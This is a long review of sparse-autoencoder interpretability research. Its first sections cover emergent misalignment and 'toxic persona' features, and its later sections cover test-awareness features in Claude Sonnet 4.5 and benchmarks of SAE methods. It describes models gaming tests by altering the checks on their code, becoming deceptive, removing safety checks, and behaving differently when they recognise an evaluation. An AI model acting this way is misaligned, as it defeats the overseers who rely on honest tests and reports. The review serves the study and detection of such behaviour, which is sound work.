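In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

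In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Copies trained on correct answers didn't change in this way. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

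Rewarding a model for wrong answers also made it generally misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues thought this showed that general misalignment was "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already had a representation of it.

### The toxic persona feature

To look for that representation, they trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of a version of GPT-4o from before its chat training. They ran 44 questions likely to draw out bad behaviour through the original chat model and nine misaligned copies, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the copies. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

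Wang and colleagues call the strongest of the ten features "toxic persona." It had the tenth-largest rise, and none of the nine features that rose more made the final list. On web text, the toxic persona feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about firing at mansions. In chat data, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules.

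Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The table gives each feature's rank by how much it rose, first on the 44 questions and then on examples from the fine-tuning data.

| Feature | Texts that activate it | Rank on the questions | Rank on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Toxic speech by dubious characters | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | 31 | 45 |
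| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | Events played down in fiction | 249 | 322 |
| "What not to do" | Sarcastic opposites of common sense | 340 | 795 |

Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Offered one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Turning the feature down in the misaligned copies reduced their misalignment. This second result is more informative because the feature was already unusually active in those copies. It doesn't prove that the increase in the feature's activity caused the behaviour, because turning the feature down strongly can do more than cancel that increase.

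The features have different effects. Turning up the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts, but not to make more factual errors. Turning up the sarcasm and satire feature did produce factual errors.

### Separating misaligned models from normal ones

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues had picked the feature because it rose in many of the same copies, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Their tests on models that did not appear misaligned are more informative.

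In one such test, the researchers mixed good and bad examples in the fine-tuning data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. The misalignment score became clearly positive at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another test, the researchers trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. This model also scored zero on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active in it than in a copy that hadn't learned to cheat. In further evaluations, the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal.

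Wang and colleagues see these results as a possible early warning. In the cheating model, the feature pointed to real problems that the main evaluation had missed. For the 5% mixture, only a better evaluation could show whether the warning was a false alarm. Fine-tuning on human-written answers sometimes produced bad advice without much activity in the feature, but this advice tended to be muddled as well as harmful, and Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause.

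### Why bad advice would activate a villain

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, some of which make bad advice more likely. They propose that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those characters, along with everything else they tend to say. To test part of this, they turned up the toxic persona feature in the original model and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore pushes the model to activate the feature from the start.

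This doesn't explain why the model becomes generally misaligned instead of learning to give bad advice only about cars. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two outcomes and found that general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation.

Wang and colleagues reversed the change in the copy trained on insecure code with only 35 steps of training on secure code, using four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which represented one ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. However, the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. Training on an unrelated subject seems to suppress the broad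 misbehaviour more than it undoes what the model learned from the insecure code.

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation fell most during training. The one that fell furthest is the most active feature in the dictionary on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. On web text, it responds to instructions and explanations for consumers, written in a tone like ChatGPT's. Turning it back up in the misaligned copies brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1%. Many of the features that restored good behaviour when turned up caused little bad behaviour when turned down in the original model. Training on bad advice had apparently weakened the usual assistant character as well as strengthening the villainous one.

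### How much of this was unanticipated

Features for villains and sarcasm unexpectedly helped explain how training on insecure code changes a model. GPT-4o would be expected to represent such familiar concepts, but someone guessing beforehand might reasonably have suggested features for security flaws or carelessness as the explanation.

Even the role was partly foreseen, since Wang and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a model's truthfulness depends on which of several personas it adopts. A "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active in copies of the model trained on obviously wrong answers than in those trained on subtly wrong ones, and the first group also gave more absurd answers. The role of sarcasm was harder to predict, though it makes sense in retrospect because obviously wrong advice reads like satire.

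The search was also more guided than the ranking step suggests. The 44 questions were chosen to elicit misalignment, and a feature could reach the final ten only if it made GPT-4o say malicious things, so the search was likely to select a feature for toxic speech.

The ranks on the training data, in the last column of the table, are better evidence of what an unguided search can do. Computing them required no misalignment questions, yet the four main persona features ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million. Someone reading through the top 100 would have come across them, but might not have seen their importance. Wang and colleagues also say they don't know how the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

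### Whether an average would have been enough

The simplest alternative is to subtract the model's average activation vector before training from its average afterwards. The two methods are closely related. An activation vector is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, so

x̄_after − x̄_before = Σ Δ_i d_i + (change in the average error)

where d_i is the direction of feature i. The plain difference is a single direction that adds up every change, including changes in formatting and subject matter. The SAE splits most of it into parts that people can read and test one at a time.

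A more targeted version subtracts the average for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that another group, working at the same time, used this method to find a direction that made a normal model misaligned when added and made many misaligned models behave better when removed. Such a direction may also capture differences in content or style, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cautions about its own version, which was computed from 50 pairs of answers.

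Nadaf found a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful, so any difference in the activation vectors had to come from the description. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay in largely overlapping subspaces. Removing the shared part throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked learning from the fine-tuning data altogether, not just generalization beyond it.

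These directions come from different models, so checking whether they match GPT-4o's toxic persona feature isn't straightforward. But they show that simple contrasts can find directions that control the same behaviour. The contrasts require either labelled answers or a prior guess that personas matter, which was easy to make by 2026.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". Researchers might therefore have been able to discover such personas in 2025 without looking inside a model. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods did, but this is based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

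### Replications in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It compared copies of each model trained on bad advice with copies trained on good advice from the same field. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

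Most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many tracked single tokens or the structure of a conversation. The researchers read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, favouring themes reported in earlier studies, so the replication was a more targeted search than the original. About a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment when amplified. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The strongest feature in Qwen made only 16% of answers misaligned.

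As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. These almost never produced coherent misalignment, averaging 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So the labels helped identify features that mattered, but the size of a feature's rise did not correlate with the effect of steering with it. Ranking features by change can narrow the list of candidates, but those at the top are no more likely to be causes than the others on the list.

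Vetter and colleagues also looked for the origin of these features by finding the web pages that activate them most. These included stories about villains, domination and abuse, as well as sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on lightly cleaned versions of these pages did not produce coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material produced it in up to 10% of answers. They don't yet know whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style explains the difference.

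In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that a persona direction has a causal role in Qwen2.5, which supports the persona account. But Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast between insecure code and security-course code in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on security-course code did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the standard evaluation, in which another language model grades answers to eight open-ended questions, is unrealistic and sensitive to its cut-offs.

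### Signs of fakeness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, without a known fault to explain. The model's *System Card* (2025) compares a version from early in post-training with the final one. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the features whose activity increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. Anthropic interpreted this as a growing internal recognition that the scenarios were artificial.

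The same lists contained many features with no evident relevance, such as colons after field names, fragments of words and JavaScript. People had to decide which features were interesting, and they rewrote several of the automated labels. They also had a reason to notice signs of fakeness, because the model had begun to write more often that it was being tested. The features added evidence that the model recognized this from the scenario itself, before it had written anything. As with GPT-4o, the concepts were ordinary, and the new finding was that they had become stronger in this setting and might affect the results of safety tests.

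To find out whether they did, the researchers turned down these four features and several related directions. The model mentioned being tested less often. In some scenarios it also misbehaved somewhat more often, though no more than earlier Claude models. In others its behaviour didn't change. Random features had weaker effects. This suggests that recognising a test accounts for only part of the model's good behaviour in tests.

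Some of the related directions came from subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from those on another, such as a prompt calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. These directions had similar effects to the SAE features, and one was among the strongest of all. The SAE's advantage was again that it helped researchers choose what to test.

The features were much less useful for predicting the model's behaviour without intervention. In an early version of the model, their normal activity distinguished the runs that would go wrong only slightly better than chance. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had risen, but did not treat this as proof that there was nothing to find. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects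 on its behaviour so far.

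## Finding unknown concepts in headlines, preference data and rhyming verse

SAE features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more useful for suggesting tests than for predicting misbehaviour. This fits the distinction Peng and colleagues draw between tasks that take a known concept as input, where SAEs do poorly, and tasks that produce unknown concepts as output, where they do well.

A concept counts as unknown if the researcher "cannot specify the particular concept that answers their question", so an SAE can discover unknown concepts even if people already have names for all of them.

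The argument was a response to bad results from early 2025, including those of two large benchmarks.

### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on Gemma-2-9B's activation vectors at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

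With so many tasks, SAE probes would do best on some by luck. The researchers therefore selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, and tested whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on unseen test data. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less prone to overfitting. They found no average benefit when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some training labels were wrong. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, probes trained to detect the phrase "living room" were tested on texts in a different language. The SAE probe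 relied partly on a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for materials used in scientific experiments.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each concept. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any grade makes the score zero. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

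| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Most of the SAE's shortfall in detection came from the descriptions given to its features. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a feature, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually had a suitable feature under a different description. This is a modest result, because a classifier that counted words reached 0.914 with the same examples. Picking features this way did not improve steering.

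In the DeepMind test that led the team to cut back its SAE research, Smith and colleagues found that no single SAE feature could fit even the training examples of harmful requests. About 20 features together could, but they did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original vectors, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still saw promise in using SAEs to debug puzzling behaviour and listed hypothesis generation among the few encouraging applications.

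### Choosing features that steer

Later work improved the steering results by choosing features differently. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores each feature on how well the tokens it promotes match the text on which it fires, and separately on how well they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. Features that scored highly on the second measure steered much better, while those that scored highly only on the first were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature fires, so picking features by label, as in AxBench, can easily select the wrong ones.

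Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that fired mostly on posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each one. On several sites, the steering scores were about as high as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but still below prompting. The comparison favours the SAE, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, while they kept only features with a good match. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see it as more useful for checking what a feature means than for everyday control.

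Feature splitting may also have lowered the scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a trained probe steer about equally well, so it helps to include the other parts of a split concept.

These results weaken the claim that SAEs are unsuited to known concepts, since part of the problem was how people chose the features. But the methods based on Stack Exchange tags and on a trained probe both need labelled examples, and anyone who has those can use a simpler method. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may become competitive for known concepts. They also acknowledge the objection that the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, may all involve known concepts. Someone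 who thinks so could accept their distinction between known and unknown concepts and still see little reason to work on SAEs.

### From headlines to hypotheses

The main evidence for the other half of the thesis comes from a method called HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, designed to find out which properties of a text predict some outcome. It has five steps:

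1. Convert each text into an embedding.
2. Train a small TopK SAE, with roughly a thousand features, on the embeddings.
3. Predict the outcome from the features, using a regression with an L1 penalty that drops most of them. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 are left.
4. Have GPT-4o compare texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and describe the difference. Do this three times and keep the description that best predicts which texts are which.
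5. Have GPT-4o-mini mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether the marks predict the outcome.

The fifth step tests a hypothesis written in English and doesn't use the SAE. Peng and colleagues argue that discovery therefore tolerates imperfect features better than detection does. The first-letter feature that missed "short" would be a bad detector of words starting with S, but it could still suggest the right hypothesis, and the final test would include "short". However, such gaps can weaken a feature's correlation with the outcome, and the third step might then drop the feature.

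Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much can go wrong between the feature and its description. Let Z be 1 when the feature fires and Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the description. For an outcome Y between 0 and 1, the separation

S(Z) = | E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] |

measures how much the average outcome differs between texts with and without the feature. S(Ẑ) is the same for the description. Then

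S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0))

Precision is how often the feature fires when the description fits, and recall is how often the description fits when the feature fires. If the feature has a separation of 0.30, precision and recall are both 90%, and the feature fires on 5% of texts and the description fits 5%, then δ is about 0.11 and the description must have a separation of at least 0.19. At 70% precision, δ is 0.32, which is larger than the feature's separation, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Most separations in the headline data were below 0.2, so the held-out test matters more than the theorem.

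The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. The method learned from 8,800 pairs of headlines, and the researchers tested its 20 hypotheses on another 4,400. Fifteen were statistically significant, including these:

| The headline... | Separation |
|---|---|
| mentions photographs or images | +0.26 |
| describes something embarrassing or uncomfortable | +0.16 |
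| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| asks the reader a question | −0.12 |
| mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| mentions something that helps a community | −0.16 |

Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so differences in clicks come from the headlines and not from who saw them. Surprise may still not be the cause, because headlines that mention it may differ from their alternatives in other ways.

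The researchers repeated the test on restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Across the three datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant. The best of the three rival methods produced 24 significant hypotheses by training a small network to predict the outcome and having a language model describe the network's units. Clustering the texts by topic produced 23, and asking a language model directly for hypotheses produced 20. The last method predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but some of its hypotheses, such as disappointment with the meal as a whole, nearly restate the rating. HypotheSAEs produced more specific ones, such as mentions of food poisoning.

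Researchers had already studied the headlines and speeches closely, which allows a fairer test of novelty. All 15 headline hypotheses remained significant after the team controlled for five from an earlier study that also used a language model. For the speeches, 28 of 33 remained significant after the team controlled for 300 phrases that economists had identified as typical of one party. The concepts are all familiar, but nobody had listed them as predictors. Some of the new hypotheses refine old findings. For instance, the phrase "oil companies" is more common in Democrats' speeches, and the corresponding hypothesis is that Democrats more often criticise those companies.

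### What people prefer in chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find out what people prefer in these answers. They subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained an SAE on the differences, so each feature represents a way two answers can differ, such as one using emojis. The dictionaries had only 32 features, about four of them active on each pair. The researchers then tested which features predicted people's choices between answers of similar length.

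| Dataset | One answer... | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | responds with a joke | +3 |

The people who judged the Community Alignment answers tended not to choose those that mentioned sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that these answers brought up the subject where it was irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the judges described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A chatbot trained on these choices might still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

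LMArena is a public site where visitors compare chatbots. In the pairs of answers that most strongly activated the refusal feature, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and people overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. To test whether these pairs were teaching models to prefer unsafe answers, the researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 strongest cases and trained a reward model, which learns to predict which answer people prefer. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed.

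Two other checks suggest that the features reflect people's real reasons. In one dataset, where people had explained their choices in writing, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features also predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a hard-to-interpret reward model.

Researchers also found the problem with LMArena without SAEs. Some had already seen that training on its data made models less safe, and another team found many unsafe choices by prompting language models and clustering their output. In a direct comparison, however, the SAE found over one and a half times as many significant preferences as a method that prompts a language model to propose principles, and that method missed the unsafe preferences.

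### Comparing what models write

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to compare other models' answers. Llama processes each answer, and the researchers record each feature's highest activation on any token. An earlier write-up, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compares the features to tags on a text. A tag that appears much more often in one model's answers than in another's suggests a difference in behaviour. A language model then summarises the largest differences, and another checks them against the answers.

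The method revealed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than other leading models. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton, then ended with a question about how many had left the basket. Grok-4's reply noted that the puzzle had never mentioned a basket. In another test, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that someone was evaluating it made its answers to programming problems more formal and more visibly structured. These are surprising details about familiar qualities, and anyone who suspected either could have checked without an SAE.

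### Whether a language model could propose the same hypotheses

The obvious alternative to an SAE is to give a language model the texts and ask it what stands out. In the headline study, the method that did this most directly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to propose the hypotheses. Movva and colleagues justified using an SAE partly on the grounds that a language model could read and reason about only a limited number of examples at once, but models can now handle more. Jiang and colleagues used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for their baselines, but mainly because it was cheap.

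The SAE methods therefore beat inexpensive language models of 2024 and 2025, which is little evidence of how they would compare with the strongest models of late 2026. A fair test would give a current model the same headlines, ask it for the same number of hypotheses and check them on the same held-out data. The SAE method would also have to use the current model for its labels, since a better model might improve those too.

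SAEs may keep their advantage in speed and cost, because an SAE can score a text on every feature at once, whereas the rival methods call a language model for every training text. HypotheSAEs analysed 114,000 congressional speeches in 18 minutes for $1.29. The two rivals that relied most on language models each took at least nine hours to analyse only 20,000 of the speeches, and they cost $11 and $70. For comparing several chatbots, Jiang and colleagues' method needed about a seventh as many tokens as their baselines.

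An SAE may also be more thorough than a language model. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method found the combinations, but whether the language model found them depended on the order of the texts. A stronger model may be less sensitive to order, so this advantage is less certain than the cost advantage.

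### Findings about data and findings about models

The headline study shows something about what people click on, but almost nothing about the embedding model whose output the SAE takes as input. The embedding model has to distinguish headlines that mention surprise from those that don't, but the result doesn't depend on whether it uses that distinction. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues learned about Grok-4's behaviour by running its answers through Llama, but learned nothing about how Grok-4 produces those answers.

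Jiang and colleagues searched the data used in the later training of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that maths prompts in a particular format were paired with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Prompts in that format also triggered the phrase in the trained model. This shows that the model learned the association, but not how the model represents it.

Peng and colleagues' other main example concerns a model's internal computation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations. In one couplet, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the second ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the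 model wrote any of the second. The researchers then intervened on the model and confirmed that it was planning the rhyme.

A model that produces one token at a time could have improvised the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, but found that it did. This result contradicted a definite expectation, whereas most other surprises in the field concern things nobody had thought about.

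The researchers guided the search by choosing the task and the question, but they did not have to guess which words the model might be considering. Peng and colleagues point out that the result depended on having a feature specific to rabbits, because a feature for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had already chosen its rhyme. Someone who suspected planning could also have trained a probe to predict the final word from the activation vector at the end of the first line.

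The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One active feature represented adding roughly 40 and roughly 50, and another represented a final digit of 5, which together give 95. Both are ordinary ideas about numbers, but it would have been hard to guess that the model would combine them this way.

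## Whether random dictionaries, untrained networks and single neurons show the same things

Anthropic's researchers intervened on the features and confirmed that Claude was planning its rhyme. For most features in most dictionaries, though, the only evidence is that a label fits the texts on which they fire.

In a large enough dictionary, some labels will fit by chance. Suppose a dictionary has 73,728 features, and each fires on half of all texts at random. Take 20 texts, ten of them about law. Each feature has about a 0.13% chance of sorting at least 17 of the 20 correctly, so about 95 features will do so by luck. Anyone who looked only at those 95 would think they were legal features. A second such set of 20 texts would probably rule out all 95, since the chance that at least one of them does as well again is about one in nine.

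*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so some appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Interpretability has a further weakness, because a person or language model asked what fifteen texts have in common will usually think of something.

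### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct width and number of active features.

When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

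The test packs many active features into few dimensions. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, interference from the others typically amounts to about 45% of a single feature's own strength. For 160 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it would be about 26%. The test is easier in another respect, because the artificial features occur independently, which removes the correlations that cause absorption and hedging. The result still confirms that an SAE can reconstruct vectors fairly well without finding the directions that produced them.

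For real activation vectors nobody knows the right answer, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the random starting values determine which inputs each feature responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

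The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Detection is the accuracy of the single best feature at recognising a concept such as a text's topic or language, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps feature strengths between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". An SAE scores well if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

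| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each dictionary and predict from the label which texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some features from the constrained dictionaries had coherent labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

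### How random the baselines are

These scores don't show that training a dictionary achieves nothing, because the baselines are less random than their names suggest. In the frozen-decoder version, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, which is what a label describes. Only the frozen-encoder version makes the firing patterns random, and its labels were much worse, with about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

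The soft-frozen decoder also has a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be

0.8 r + 0.6 u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the result still has length one. If u is the direction of a real concept, the feature has a similarity of 0.6 with that concept. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would manage only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept closely, which is true, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. They did tighten the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31. Detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so learned directions can't account for much of the score.

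No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder came closest on reconstruction and editing, and the frozen decoder came closest on detection. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. But the differences are often small, and researchers had used these scores to show that SAEs work. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

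The evidence for the scale of measurement error in Llama is among the weakest described so far, since it comes from one SAE and includes no steering. Running the same grouping procedure on a frozen dictionary would show how often the procedure produces a scale that someone can name. The evidence is similarly limited for the many Claude 3 Sonnet features known only from their strongest examples.

Interventions strengthen a finding only if they include a suitable control, since a partly random dictionary also did well at editing. The editing test trains a mask to choose which features to swap, and that training can find a useful combination even among poor features. The weekday experiments are stronger evidence, because moving a point to a specified place on the circle produced the specified answer. In the toxic persona work, randomly chosen features from the same list served as a control and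 almost never caused misalignment. Those features came from a trained dictionary, however, so nobody has shown that the persona would be absent from a frozen one.

The headline hypotheses are even safer because their final test doesn't use the SAE. A frozen dictionary might have suggested some of the same hypotheses, which would weaken the case for training an SAE but wouldn't invalidate the findings.

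### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control is to train an SAE as usual, but on a language model whose learning has been removed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and found that the automated labels scored higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. Méloux and colleagues now count SAEs among several methods, including probes and even causal analyses, that can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Some features of trained models clearly do come from what the model learned, but researchers often can't tell from the usual scores, averaged over a dictionary, whether a given SAE has found any of them.

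An untrained network can produce sensible features because text has structure of its own, and random weights don't destroy it. Such a network gives every token a random vector e. Its attention weights are also random and tend to be nearly equal, so the first attention layer adds something close to an average of the earlier tokens. Ignoring the other parts of the layer, the result is roughly

x ≈ e(current token) + A × average of e(earlier tokens)

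where A is a fixed random matrix. In a report of a trial, the earlier tokens include "judge", "appeal" and "plaintiff", so the average leans towards their vectors. The activation vector is therefore a sum of fixed directions, one for each word present, much as the linear representation hypothesis describes. An SAE could find a feature for the word "span" in it, and perhaps one for legal text, although the network knows nothing about law.

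This casts some doubt on the base64 features. Letters and digits are different tokens, so an untrained network keeps them apart. Fragments such as "ICAg" also appear in the tokens, so a feature for base64 that decodes to text doesn't by itself show that the model learned the distinction. The features' effects on the output are better evidence of learning. An untrained network could have a feature for "the" among mathematical words, but only training would make that feature raise the probability of "theorem" and "denominator". The same is true of the digit feature's effect on the next token.

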